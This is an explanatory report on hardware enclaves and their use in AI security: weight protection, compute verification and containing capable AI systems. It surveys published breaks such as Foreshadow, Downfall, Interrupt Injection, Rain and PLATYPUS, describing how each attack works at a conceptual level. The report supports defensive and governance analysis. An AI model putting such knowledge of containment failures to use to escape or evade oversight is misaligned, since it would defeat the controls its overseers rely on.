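# What broken hardware enclaves teach about containing highly capable AI systems

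## How hardware enclaves work and what AI security asks of them

A hardware enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is a part of a computer chip that protects the code and data inside it from the rest of the machine, even from whoever runs the machine. Intel, AMD and Nvidia build enclaves into their data-centre processors, and the large cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing". Since 2018 researchers have broken every major commercial design, in some cases with software alone and in others with inexpensive equipment attached to the memory. Over the same period, several plans for handling advanced AI safely have come to rely on enclaves or similar hardware. These plans are meant to stop thieves from copying a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), to let outsiders check what an AI company computes, or to keep a dangerous system from escaping.

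### The tenant's problem

Enclaves exist because people run programs on computers that belong to someone else. An AI company, for example, may want to run its model in a cloud provider's data centre. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) calls the company the tenant and the cloud provider the operator. The operator's machines run a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones for different tenants. On an ordinary machine, the hypervisor can read and change everything in a tenant's memory.

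The tenant can encrypt its files on disk and its traffic on the network, but the processor has to work on unencrypted data, so that protection ends when the data is used. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, list what is exposed on a rented machine while a language model runs: the user's prompt, the model's output, its intermediate results and the weights. The operator's software, a neighbouring tenant with enough privileges or a person with physical access can read all of it. Cloud companies respond with background checks, access audits and divided networks, which restrict the staff but don't change the machine itself.

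Protected computing hardware is older than the cloud. The security blog Unmitigated Risk traces the idea to smart cards, tiny computers in tamper-resistant packages whose first patents date from 1968. Hardware security modules brought the same idea to servers. IBM's 4758, on sale from 1998, ran its owner's code inside an enclosure that erased its keys if somebody opened the case, drilled through it or exposed it to extreme temperatures. Unlike the 4758, which had a visible physical boundary, a modern enclave shares a chip, its caches and its power supply with everything else running on the processor.

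The blog's author, who worked with security modules for years, blames much of the enclaves' later trouble on that move and on a change of purpose. Intel designed its first enclaves for desktop PCs, largely to keep the decryption keys for films and music from the PC's owner. Cloud companies then put them on servers where strangers' programs run side by side. This explains the breaks that exploit shared parts of a processor, but it explains the attacks on memory wiring less well, since a PC's owner could have mounted those too.

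### The parts of an enclave

The first protection an enclave provides is memory isolation. On an ordinary machine, the operating system or hypervisor decides which programs can access which memory. With an enclave, the processor controls access to the enclave's memory and blocks even the operating system and hypervisor. According to *They don't care about this* (2026), the tenant must still trust the processor, its enclave firmware and the code inside the enclave.

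AMD's current design, SEV-SNP, performs the check using a table with one 16-byte entry for every 4-kilobyte page of memory (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP*). Each entry records which virtual machine owns the page and the address where that machine expects to find it. If the hypervisor puts a different page behind an address the virtual machine has been using, assigning the new page clears a "validated" mark in its table entry, and only the virtual machine can set the mark again. The virtual machine's next read from that address therefore causes a fault, whereas an older design would have returned the wrong data without warning.

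Memory encryption protects data once it leaves the processor for main memory, which sits on separate chips connected by wires on the circuit board. An encryption engine at the edge of the processor encrypts outgoing data and decrypts incoming data, while data in the processor's caches stays unencrypted for speed. Each virtual machine has its own key, which the chip generates at random and keeps hidden from the hypervisor. The cipher also uses the memory address, so the same data encrypts differently at different addresses but identically each time it is written to the same address. Wilke writes in a University of Lübeck dissertation that access restrictions stop attacks from software, while encryption is meant to stop physical attackers.

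AMD needed several attempts to turn encryption into a usable enclave. Its first version for virtual machines, from 2016, encrypted their memory but left the contents of the processor's registers readable every time a virtual machine paused. A second version encrypted the registers, but the hypervisor could still swap pages, put back old ones, or make two addresses point to the same page without reading their contents. The ownership table in SEV-SNP prevents this.

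Asad and colleagues say the resulting guarantee is that a virtual machine reading a private page gets either the value it last wrote or an error. That holds against a hypervisor acting alone. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that it fails once someone has also put a device on the memory wires, because the encryption in AMD's and Intel's server processors does not prove that data is current. An attacker who blocks a write to memory leaves the old data in place, and that data still decrypts correctly.

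Isolation and encryption would be of little use to a tenant who could not tell which program was running behind them. So the chip takes a measurement of the software as it loads. It relies on a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the data changes. SEV-SNP builds its fingerprint page by page:

new fingerprint = SHA-384(old fingerprint, SHA-384(page contents), address, page type, permissions)

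SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Each step takes in the result of the previous one, so the final value depends on every byte, where each page goes and the order in which pages are loaded.

A remote party can rely on a fingerprint only if it is signed. During manufacture, the vendor burns a different secret into each chip's fuses. The chip uses that secret to derive an attestation key, the secret key with which it signs statements about its own state. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes how the vendor issues certificates for the attestation key that lead back to the vendor's own master key. A chip's root of trust is the built-in keys and code on which all its other security claims rest.

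On AMD's processors, the attestation key also depends on the firmware version, so a key stolen from a chip with old firmware should not work for newer firmware. In practice, the fused secret has been less secure than intended. Asad and colleagues report that in 2026 Shen and Qin extracted the seed of these keys from first-generation SEV-SNP processors using only software.

An attestation is a signed statement of what software a chip has loaded. Anyone with the vendor's certificates can check it from anywhere.

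### One attestation from start-up to key release

Suppose an AI company has stored its encrypted weights on the operator's disks and keeps the decryption key on a server it controls. The rented machine has an AMD processor.

When the machine powers on, a small separate processor on the same chip, which AMD calls the Secure Processor, starts before the main cores and runs its own firmware. The hypervisor sends it a command to create a virtual machine. The Secure Processor then generates a memory key, takes in the company's software page by page and computes the fingerprint as it goes. In a typical launch, the fingerprint covers the start-up firmware, the Linux kernel and its command line, a first set of files and the initial state of the processor. It doesn't cover anything the virtual machine later loads from disk or the network, so the measured software has to check it.

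Once running, the virtual machine creates a new public and private key pair. The company's key server sends it a random number. The virtual machine hashes the public key and the random number together and passes the hash to the Secure Processor, which reserves 64 bytes in each report for such data. The Secure Processor adds the fingerprint, the firmware versions and the machine's security settings, then signs the whole report, which is about a kilobyte, with the attestation key.

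The key server then checks the report. It fetches the chip's certificate from AMD and follows the signatures from there to AMD's master key. The server should keep its own copy of that key, because an attacker on the network could supply a false one. It also checks that AMD has not revoked the certificate and verifies the signature on the report. These steps establish only that the report comes from a genuine AMD chip. The server then compares the fingerprint with the one it expects and confirms that debugging is off, that the firmware is recent enough, and that the report contains the server's own random number, which rules out a replayed old report.

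If everything matches, the server encrypts the decryption key so that only the holder of the fresh private key can open it, then sends it to the virtual machine, which decrypts the weights inside its protected memory. Gloria Z stresses the order of these steps because software that loads weights before the check leaves secrets for a time in a machine that nobody outside has verified. According to Unmitigated Risk, a reference design that Nvidia published in March 2026 follows the same sequence.

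Someone who stole an attestation key could use a computer with no protection to sign a report containing the expected fingerprint, and the key server would send them the key that decrypts the weights.

Even an honest report only identifies a program by its fingerprint, without showing whether the program is secure. A flawed or backdoored program still gets a valid attestation, and a program keeps its attestation if an attacker takes it over after launch. The tenant also has to know the right fingerprint in advance. For someone else's software, that means building an identical copy from the source code, and a single timestamp left in a file can prevent a match. The fingerprint can also leave out important settings. Gloria Z points to an audit of WhatsApp's enclave system by the security firm Trail of Bits, which found this kind of gap to be a major source of vulnerabilities.

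The connection can also be attacked. Binding a fresh key to the report, as in the example, is the standard way to make sure that the tenant is talking to the machine that produced the report. A study led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that none of seven ways to bind a report to a connection prevented an attacker from diverting the client to a compromised machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The reports described the software correctly but did not establish which server the client had reached.

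### One program, a whole machine, a GPU

Commercial enclaves differ mainly in how much they enclose. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), introduced in 2015, protect a single program or part of one. The measurement is easy to interpret because one program gives one fingerprint, and the enclave contains little code that could go wrong. But developers had to split their programs into protected and unprotected parts, and the early versions offered only 128 megabytes of protected memory, far too little for a large AI model. Intel dropped SGX from its consumer processors in 2021. In October 2026 it announced that the coming Diamond Rapids server chips would be the last to have it, with support for existing machines into the early 2030s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

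Intel is concentrating instead on Trust Domain Extensions, or TDX. Like AMD's SEV-SNP, TDX protects a confidential virtual machine, an enclave that holds a whole virtual computer with its operating system. Existing software runs in it with little or no change, which is why most current proposals for AI use this type. The drawback is that much more code runs inside the enclave, and a flaw in the tenant's operating system can undo the protection even if the chip has no fault.

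Large AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory and their own link to the main processor (CPU). Nvidia introduced a confidential computing mode with its H100 chip but has published little about how it works. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University, 2026) reconstructs much of the design from patents, open driver code and experiments. Each GPU has an identity key burned in at manufacture and signs its own attestation reports. A firewall keeps the host out of a protected region of GPU memory, where the model and its data sit unencrypted because the GPU has to compute on them. The operator can tap the link between the CPU and GPU, so both ends encrypt what they send over it.

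Nvidia's mode works only together with a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, which holds the code and data before they go to the GPU. The driver inside the virtual machine sets up the encryption keys with the GPU and has full authority to configure the chip. Software in the same virtual machine also checks the GPU's attestation. An intruder who breaks into the virtual machine therefore doesn't need to attack the GPU, and Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise there also undermines the GPU's protection. This means a weakness in TDX or SEV-SNP is also a weakness in confidential AI on Nvidia hardware.

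Gu and colleagues found smaller gaps in the link. They intercepted commands passing between the driver and the GPU's control processor and decoded 1,588 types. The contents were encrypted, but most of the accompanying bookkeeping data was not. A hostile host could see which operations were in progress and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them by altering that data. This falls well short of reading a model's weights. The group reported its findings to Nvidia. It could test only a single H100 because its machine did not support confidential mode across several GPUs.

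Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips also encrypt the links between GPUs, which matters for models too large to fit on one GPU. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential computing company Confidential.ai, tested a machine with eight of these GPUs. Running a model in confidential mode lowered throughput by about 1 to 3 per cent with well-configured software and by 30 to 40 per cent with standard software as shipped. Training throughput fell by 10 to 13 per cent. They assumed the protection was secure and measured only the slowdown. Still, the slowdown is now small enough that an AI company can decide whether to use confidential mode based on whether the protection holds.

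### Who attacks, and with what access

Whether an enclave stays secure depends on the attacker. A threat model lists the attackers and kinds of access that a design is meant to withstand, and those it leaves out. Three attackers matter for the breaks since 2018.

The weakest attacker is other software on the same machine, such as another tenant's program. It has no special privileges, and every enclave design is meant to keep it out.

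An operator with full software privileges can do far more. According to Asad and colleagues, a hostile hypervisor can read and write any memory on the host, decide which physical pages a virtual machine gets, interrupt, pause and copy the virtual machine at will, and control the devices presented to it. Enclaves are designed mainly to withstand this attacker. They do not guarantee that the virtual machine keeps running, because the operator can always shut it off.

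Hardware enclaves also let the operator observe a good deal. A side channel is an effect of a computation, such as its timing, power use or pattern of memory access, that reveals secrets. The hypervisor can time a virtual machine's operations and can often see which parts of memory the machine uses, even when the contents are unreadable. Bertani et al., in *Confidential Computing*, compared the threat models of four commercial designs, including TDX and AMD's SEV, and all four models exclude architectural side channels. AMD has closed some of these channels in newer chips but has not promised to close all of them.

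The third attacker has physical access to the hardware. This may be a technician with a key to the server room, a thief, or the operator itself. This attacker can attach an interposer, a device placed between a processor and its memory that reads or alters the data passing between them. The attacker can also use fault injection, which causes a chip to make errors, for example by disturbing its voltage, to defeat its protections.

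According to Asad and colleagues, AMD's threat model trusts the processor package but not the memory chips or the wires, and encryption helps against someone who steals a memory module. But the same threat model excludes interposers, voltage attacks and opening up the chip, so the tenant has to trust whoever hosts the machine not to try them. In most clouds the host also runs the hypervisor, so the tenant must trust the company not to attack the hardware while distrusting the software it controls. Intel also excludes interposers. After researchers showed in October 2025 that one could defeat its newest server enclaves, Intel repeated in its notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks were out of scope.

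This limit may be reasonable for a business that rents servers from a reputable cloud company, which has locked rooms, cameras and a reputation to protect. Gloria Z points out that the arrangement fails when one state uses enclaves to check another's compliance with an AI treaty, because the inspected state owns the building, can spend as long as it wants with the chips, and may have influence over their manufacturer.

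### Three uses in AI

Protecting weights means that nobody who operates, shares or physically holds the machine running a model can copy the model. Verifying computing means that an AI company can prove to a regulator or a foreign government which models its chips run and what limits apply to them, so a forged attestation does as much harm as a stolen secret. Isolating an AI means containment, or preventing the system from affecting anything outside the environment it was given. Enclaves were designed to keep others out, not to confine the program inside.

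## Foreshadow and the speculative-execution breaks since 2018

Several enclave breaks that can be carried out with software alone exploit speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it has determined whether the program needs them. Nearly all fast processors do this, with or without enclaves. Researchers made the dangers public in January 2018, and by August they had used speculative execution to read the contents of Intel's SGX enclaves and steal the keys that sign SGX attestations.

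### Discarded work leaves traces

A café cook sees a regular customer and starts her usual omelette before she orders. If she asks for the omelette, it arrives sooner. If she asks for porridge, the cook throws the omelette away and leaves it off her bill, but the eggs are now on the counter instead of in the storeroom. The next customer who orders eggs gets them slightly faster and can work out, by timing the wait, what the cook had started to make.

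A processor could carry out hundreds of instructions in the time it takes one piece of data to arrive from main memory. To reduce the waiting, it keeps recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip, and it guesses what a program will do next and works ahead.

Suppose a program holds a list of 100 entries and returns the entry whose number a user supplies. It first checks that the number is no larger than 100. If the check has passed a thousand times, the processor predicts that it will pass again and reads the entry before the comparison finishes. A user who then asks for entry 5,000 makes the processor read memory far past the end of the list, where someone else's password may be stored. The processor soon detects the mistake and discards the result, so the program never returns the password. But if the program's next step used the value it read to choose another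 piece of data to load, that second piece stays in the cache. An attacker can time how long each possible piece takes to load, identify the one that was already cached, and so learn the value.

This attack is called Spectre. The program in the example has no bug in the ordinary sense, since its check is correct. Meltdown, published at the same time, doesn't depend on the victim's program. The attacker's own program tries to read the operating system's memory. *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2019) explains that vulnerable processors blocked such reads only when they completed the instruction, and by then later instructions could already have used the forbidden data. The processor cancelled those instructions but left their traces in the cache.

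Chip designers could repair Meltdown by enforcing the ban earlier. Spectre follows from guessing itself, and the only reliable cure is to stop guessing.

### What Foreshadow took from SGX

Intel's documentation for SGX stated that "enclave memory cannot be read or written from outside the enclave", regardless of the program's privileges. Meltdown did not violate this guarantee, because the chip normally returns a dummy value when outside code reads enclave memory, leaving no secret for the attack to recover. SGX did not protect against side channels, and researchers had already used them to extract secrets from enclaves. But those attacks depended on weaknesses in the enclave's own code, which its developers could in principle remove.

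Foreshadow, an attack by Van Bulck and colleagues, exploited address translation to read enclaves whose code had no such weakness. Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, which the processor converts to physical ones using a table that the operating system maintains. If the table marks an entry as invalid, the conversion should stop. Intel's chips did stop it, but they also used the physical address left in the entry to look in the L1 cache, the one closest to the processor core, and passed whatever they found to the next instructions. Intel named this flaw L1 Terminal Fault. The chip substituted its dummy value only after a successful conversion, so that protection never took effect. Memory encryption did not help either, because data in the caches is unencrypted.

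The attack needed no equipment. An ordinary program on the same machine could read an enclave's secrets if they were in the L1 cache. An attacker who controlled the operating system could make the processor load any part of the enclave into that cache, and so copy the enclave's whole memory, even while the enclave was not running. According to the discoverers' website (*Foreshadow*, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018), the flaw affected every Intel Core processor that had SGX at the time.

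The group then attacked enclaves that Intel had written. SGX gives each enclave a sealing key for encrypting data stored on disk. Intel's Quoting Enclave used its sealing key to encrypt the machine's attestation key. Van Bulck and colleagues read the sealing key, decrypted the attestation key and signed attestations for programs running outside any enclave. Intel's attestation service accepted these attestations. Intel's engineers had taken extra precautions in the Quoting Enclave, such as erasing sensitive data as soon as possible, and nobody had found an obvious flaw in it. These precautions did not prevent the attack because it exploited a flaw in the processor.

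Reading one enclave's memory exposes one victim's data, on a machine the attacker already shares or controls. A stolen attestation key also endangers people who have never used that machine, because customers anywhere may trust a forged attestation and send the attacker their secrets. The attacker can also return invented results. Foreshadow could not alter an enclave's memory directly, but the stolen keys let an attacker forge attestations and change stored data without detection.

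The theft was made worse by a privacy feature of SGX, whose attestations didn't reveal which machine had signed them. One stolen key could therefore sign attestations for any number of fake enclaves, and nobody could tell them from real ones until Intel revoked the key. AMD's chip-specific certificates at least tie all forgeries made with a stolen key to a single chip's identity.

Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium reported the flaw to Intel on 3 January 2018. A second team, from Israel, the United States and Australia, reported it independently on 23 January. Intel then discovered related variants that reached well beyond SGX, allowing a program to read the operating system's memory and one virtual machine to read another's. The patches for Spectre and Meltdown had no effect on Foreshadow. Fixing it required new microcode (the processor's updatable internal instructions) and changes to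 operating systems and hypervisors. Intel corrected the flaw in the silicon of later chips, but no patch can make a leaked key secret again.

### New leaks

Parts of a processor other than caches also retain traces of discarded work. In August 2023, *Downfall* (Moghimi 2023) described a leak in Intel's Gather instruction, which speeds up the collection of data scattered through memory. During speculative execution, Gather exposed the contents of internal registers that other programs on the same core had used. The flaw affected sixth- to eleventh-generation Intel Core processors and related server chips. An attacker had to run a program on the same physical core as the victim, which is common on shared machines.

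Moghimi took two weeks to develop a working attack that stole encryption keys from another user. He also extracted an SGX sealing key, the kind of key Foreshadow had used to get the attestation key. Earlier defences did not stop him. By his account, the affected chips had been in use for at least nine years, and he and Intel kept the flaw confidential for almost a year while Intel prepared new microcode. That microcode stops the Gather instruction from passing on data speculatively.

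Researchers had found most of these leaks by hand. *TREVEX* (2026), from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, automated the search. The tool tests finished chips without access to their design and looks for data that appears where it does not belong during speculative execution. In tests on 20 processor designs from Intel, AMD and the Chinese manufacturer Zhaoxin, it detected known flaws and a new one, in which AMD chips leak data through the unit that divides fractional numbers.

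The new leak is minor for enclaves. AMD (2026) lists only products from its first Zen generations as affected, and these are older than SEV-SNP. It rates the severity at 2.0 on a ten-point scale because privileged code seldom uses this kind of arithmetic. An operating system setting can close the leak. *TREVEX* treats the leak as somewhat more serious and reports that even a malicious website could exploit it. The flaw had been in chips on sale since 2017, and an automatic tool found it without inside knowledge of them.

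### Repairs that failed

Other attacks since 2018 have exploited flaws that vendors had already patched. One series uses a variant of Spectre in which the attacker manipulates the records a processor uses to predict where a program will jump next. *TONTOU* (Trujillo and Yan, 2026) traces the defences against this variant. Software makers first adopted one called retpoline, which the Retbleed attack broke in 2022. AMD replaced it with a second defence, which the Inception attack broke in 2023, and then with a third, called saferet.

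Trujillo and Yan, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), broke saferet in August 2026. Defences like saferet wipe or isolate the prediction records so that nothing an attacker has planted survives. There is always a short gap between the wipe and the processor's use of the records, and in saferet it is two instructions long. The researchers' technique, Interrupt Injection, makes the processor pause in that gap to handle an interrupt, a routine task such as responding to a timer. Handling the interrupt contaminates the records again.

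The researchers tested two Intel and two AMD processors. They caused wrong predictions on both Intel chips and one AMD chip, but built a complete attack only on that AMD chip, a Zen 2 model. An unprivileged program on an up-to-date Linux system read the operating system's memory at 5.47 bytes per second, with about 92 per cent accuracy. It found the file that holds the administrator's scrambled password in five of ten attempts, which took 18 minutes each on average. The Intel tests relied on code the researchers had added to the operating system, so they are weaker evidence of danger to a normal machine.

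AMD released a patch. Intel confirmed the behaviour and paid the researchers a bonus but required no new fix, on the grounds that practical exploitability "depends on many factors". Trujillo and Yan did not attack an enclave, but they point out that a hostile operator can interrupt one at a chosen moment in other ways that are not available to ordinary programs.

Foreshadow's own flaw also became exploitable again. Cloud companies still rent out older Intel chips that have only software defences against it. These defences keep one customer's data out of the L1 cache while another customer's virtual machine is using the same core. Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues got around them in *Rain* (2026), using a fragment of code in the hypervisor. The fragment could speculatively load data from beyond the end of a list, as in the Spectre example, but did nothing afterwards that would reveal the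 value, so developers considered such fragments harmless. But this one brought a victim's data into the L1 cache, where Foreshadow's flaw let the attacker read it.

The group rented virtual machines on Google's cloud through ordinary accounts and attacked only its own machines, with Google's permission. On a heavily loaded server, the group extracted a web server's private key in all ten runs, in about 15 hours on average. Google had tried to remove all such fragments from the hypervisor code in 2020 but had missed the one this attack used. Google agreed that its customers had been at risk, paid more than $150,000 for the discovery and added a broader defence. On Amazon's cloud, the same attack obtained only harmless data about the host, because Amazon's hypervisor keeps customers' memory out of its own address space.

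Cloudflare's Workers service runs thousands of customers' small programs in a single process, because separate processes would start more slowly and take more computing to switch between. The company relies on the JavaScript engine to keep the programs apart. In a 2021 test of a Spectre attack, Cloudflare staff leaked 120 bits per hour under ideal conditions. The company then introduced a detector that moves programs behaving like a Spectre attack into separate processes.

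In August 2026, Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues reported in *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* that this defence had been insufficient. The group, from Cloudflare and the University of Edinburgh, leaked up to 12 bits per second on the live service, 360 times the earlier rate, with 99.16 per cent accuracy. At that rate, leaking a 256-bit key would take about 21 seconds instead of more than two hours. The researchers owned both the attacking program and the victim, and had placed a login token in the victim's memory for the test.

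*A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* (Schwarzl and Pedersen, 2026), Cloudflare's own account, explains why the detector missed the attack. The detector isolated a suspicious program only after the program finished running, and the researchers could keep one run going for hours. The attack also produced so much network traffic that its warning signs looked weak by comparison.

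Cloudflare has since extended its detection to long runs. It has removed many of the memory pointers that the attack relied on, and since September 2025 it has used a processor feature that places each customer's memory behind a hardware check. Schwarzl and Pedersen say neither of the last two changes fully fixes the problem. Other Spectre variants may still work, and the hardware supports only a limited number of separate domains. Workers does not use enclaves, so its failure is not direct evidence about them. But Cloudflare's defence failed even though the company controlled all the software involved, had studied this particular risk and was watching for attacks.

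### What the repairs cost

Processor makers cannot simply remove speculation, because much of a modern processor's speed comes from it. Small security chips can do without it, but a data-centre processor would spend much of its time waiting. Vendors therefore block particular ways of exploiting speculation and leave the rest in place, and even these partial repairs can slow the processor significantly.

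Intel estimated that the Downfall patch could add up to 50 per cent overhead for some workloads. The Linux publication Phoronix measured performance losses of up to 39 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Downfall Mitigations Drop Performance Up to 39%, Tests Show*. The slowdown depends on how heavily a program uses Gather. One alternative was to turn off simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs share a core. That reduces computing speed by about 30 per cent and gives only partial protection, according to TechRepublic's *Downfall Vulnerability Affects Millions of Intel CPUs With Strong Data Leak Impact*.

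The fix for Load Value Injection, a 2020 flaw that mattered most for SGX, slowed some software even more. Phoronix's *The Brutal Performance Impact From Mitigating The LVI Vulnerability* reported that some operations in Google's LevelDB database took nearly twice as long with the fix. Most users did not need to apply it so widely.

These figures come from badly affected programs, and better engineering can reduce them. *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, Behrens's MIT doctoral thesis, presents an operating-system design that eliminates up to half of the overhead on older processors. For some flaws, though, vendors have judged the overhead of a complete fix too high to accept. Hertogh and colleagues say that companies would have to turn off the hardware that translates virtual machines' memory addresses to close Foreshadow's flaw fully on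 older cloud servers. They chose partial measures with less overhead, and the attack in *Rain* exploited what those left open.

Interrupt Injection poses a similar problem. Blocking interrupts during the vulnerable gap would probably slow machines too much, according to the MIT News article *New type of attack can slip past the defenses*. Wiping the prediction records again after each interrupt instead looks workable on AMD chips, but it could make the attack more reliable on some Intel chips.

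An AI company may be able to use stricter defences than a general cloud provider can. Its models run mostly on GPUs, so a slower CPU would probably slow them less than it would slow a database.

### Patched systems and real attacks

Chip makers often reply that patched systems resist the known attacks and that the research has little to do with real crime. After Moghimi published Downfall, an Intel spokesperson said in TechTarget's *Google unveils 'Downfall' attacks, vulnerability in Intel chips* that Moghimi had worked in "the controlled conditions of a research environment". In August 2026, AMD said in *Efficient Symbolic Execution for Reviving Arbitrary Speculative Code Execution* that another Spectre-type technique was not a new vulnerability and that existing guidance was effective. Even VUSec, the Amsterdam research group behind *Rain*, acknowledges that these attacks take rare expertise,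 leak data slowly and unreliably, and work only if the attacker shares a processor with the victim.

The claim about patches is partly right. Newer Intel chips don't have Foreshadow's flaw, and Amazon's layered defence held against an attack that combined two old flaws in a new way. But Interrupt Injection and the attack on Google's cloud both succeeded against systems with current patches. A patch stops the attacks known when it was written, and researchers have kept finding others.

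With enclaves, the operator who installs the patches may be the attacker. A tenant can refuse to release secrets unless the attestation shows recent firmware, which covers repairs made in microcode. But the defence that protected Amazon's customers and the one Google added are both part of the hypervisor, which an enclave's threat model assumes is hostile. The tenant therefore has to rely on repairs in the processor and in its own software.

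Recorded use of these attacks by criminals appears to be rare. Hertogh and colleagues knew of no earlier report of a realistic attack on a commercial cloud, and Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had exploited its service in the previous three years. But such attacks are hard to detect. Foreshadow leaves no trace in ordinary logs, and standard antivirus software cannot recognise Downfall. Amazon and Google told Hertogh's team that their monitoring had detected nothing during several months of attacks, although Google had been watching for some attacks of this kind since 2018.

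The lack of recorded cases is therefore better evidence about ordinary criminals, who have easier ways to steal, than about an intelligence service that wants one company's model. Two teams independently reported Foreshadow within three weeks of each other, so others may also find a flaw before it is published.

Slow leakage makes large amounts of data impractical to steal. At the 5.47 bytes per second of Interrupt Injection, copying a terabyte of weights would take almost 6,000 years. But an operator that already has the encrypted weights on its disks needs only the decryption key. A typical key is 32 bytes, and an attacker who had located it could read it at that rate in about six seconds, plus time for repeated reads to correct errors.

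## PLATYPUS, Plundervolt and other breaks through the power supply

A chip maker can restrict speculation by giving up some speed, but every chip needs electricity, and attackers can exploit the power supply in two ways. The amount of power a chip draws reveals something about the data it is processing, and disturbing the supply can make the chip miscalculate. Researchers first used both effects against small devices, such as smart cards, that they had physical access to. They later used both against Intel's SGX enclaves through software alone, because Intel's processors have an energy meter and a voltage control that programs could reach.

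### Power analysis

A transistor uses a little energy each time it switches, and different data makes different numbers of transistors switch. In June 1998 the cryptographer Paul Kocher told a mailing list, in a message headed *Differential Power Analysis*, that his company had developed attacks that used this effect against devices such as smart cards. In a 2008 interview with the trade magazine GCN, he compared the technique to working out a safe's combination by listening to its clicks.

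Sometimes an attacker can read a secret key from a single recording of a chip's power use. A simple program for RSA, a common method for signing and encrypting data, goes through the key bit by bit, squaring a number each time and doing an extra multiplication if the bit is 1. If the extra multiplications are visible in the recording, the attacker can tell which bits are 1.

Usually the data affects power draw much less than the chip's other activity does, so the attacker has to average many recordings. Suppose a chip compares one secret bit with each input bit it receives, and the result is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The chip draws 100 units of power when the result is 0 and 101 when it is 1, but its other activity adds or subtracts a random amount, typically 10 units. The attacker can learn almost nothing about the secret from a single reading of 108.

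An attacker who knows the inputs takes 10,000 readings. She puts those for input 1 in one pile and those for input 0 in another, then averages each pile. If the secret is 0, the pile for input 1 should average 1 unit more than the other. If the secret is 1, it should average 1 unit less. The random amounts largely cancel out, leaving an uncertainty in the difference between the averages of about

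2 × 10 / √10,000 = 0.2 units

so a difference of 1 unit is easy to see. With only 100 readings, the uncertainty would be 2 units and would hide it.

*Differential Power Analysis*, the paper by Kocher, Jaffe and Jun that followed Kocher's message, applies this sorting to DES, a cipher then in wide use. DES uses its key in pieces of six bits, so each piece has 64 possible values. The attacker uses each value to predict one bit inside the calculation, then sorts the recordings by that prediction. The right value produces a clear difference between the averages at the moment when the chip handles the predicted bit, while a wrong value sorts the recordings more or less at random, so the averages barely differ. The attacker needs at most 512 guesses to find 48 of the key's 56 bits, compared with up to 281 trillion if those 48 bits were guessed together, and can then find the remaining eight by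 trial.

On one smart card, a single bit changed the current by about 40 millionths of an ampere. The current ordinarily varied by several times that amount, but the change was clear from 10,000 recordings. Suitable measuring equipment cost less than $400 at the time. Kocher and his co-authors had extracted keys from almost 50 products.

Designers can weaken the signal or add noise, but an attacker can compensate by taking more recordings, four times as many if the signal is halved or the noise is doubled. Kocher and colleagues therefore warned that such measures could make an attack impractical but not remove the leak. They preferred systems that tolerate some leakage, for example by changing the key before an attacker can collect enough recordings.

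### PLATYPUS and the built-in energy meter

For two decades, power analysis was mainly a threat to small devices, because desktop and server processors are much faster and do far more at once. One team needed 17 days of recordings with an electromagnetic probe to get an encryption key from an Intel desktop chip. *PLATYPUS* (Lipp, Kogler and colleagues, November 2020) described attacks on Intel processors that needed no probe.

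In PLATYPUS, Lipp and colleagues used the energy meter in RAPL (Running Average Power Limit), which keeps an Intel processor within its heat and power limits. Software can read the meter, for instance to balance the load between servers, and from 2013 Linux let any logged-in user read it. An earlier researcher had tried to extract an RSA key this way and concluded that the meter updated too slowly. Intel documents an update rate of 1,000 times a second. Lipp and colleagues found that one of the meter's values changed 20,000 times a second, which was still more than 100,000 times slower than the oscilloscopes other researchers had used on microcontrollers.

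The team made up for the slow meter by repeating its measurements many times. A program with no special privileges recovered keys for AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, from an SGX enclave and from the Linux operating system. This took 26 hours on a quiet machine and up to 277 hours under realistic conditions. One version of the SGX attack needed two million measurements. Another had a signal less than a third as strong, and the team used 16 million measurements to find 12 of the key's 16 bytes. The team could find the other four by trying every combination.

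An attacker who controls the operating system decides when an enclave runs. PLATYPUS used that control to make an enclave start the same instruction repeatedly while the power meter took its reading. This made it possible to follow an RSA calculation one instruction at a time and recover the private key in 100 minutes.

The AES attack works only if the victim encrypts a lot of data that the attacker knows or can hold constant, and some chips leaked less than others. Even so, David Oswald, a co-author, told the University of Birmingham that power analysis now threatened laptops and servers as well as payment cards. A later attack called DeepTheft used the same meter to reconstruct the architecture of neural networks, according to *SleepWalk* (2025). The architecture is the arrangement of a network's layers and is much less valuable than its weights.

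Lipp and colleagues reported the problem to Intel a year before publication. Intel's *Running Average Power Limit Energy Reporting* describes a two-part fix. Linux now lets only administrators read the meter, which stops attacks from ordinary programs. But a hostile operator has administrator access, so Intel also released microcode that blurs the readings whenever SGX is on. In Intel's example, a program uses 169 joules with one set of data and 171 with another, but after the fix the meter might show anything from 165 to 185 joules for either. Machines running TDX also get blurred readings.

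Intel has had to revise this repair twice. The original version replaced the measurement with an estimate that could be wrong by up to 50 per cent. In 2021 Intel switched to adding random noise and changed how often the readings update, which typically keeps the error below 2 per cent for readings one second apart. In 2024 it extended the noise to another register that reported the same energy count on newer server chips. Less accurate readings also affect legitimate users, including anyone who wants to use them to check what a data centre is doing.

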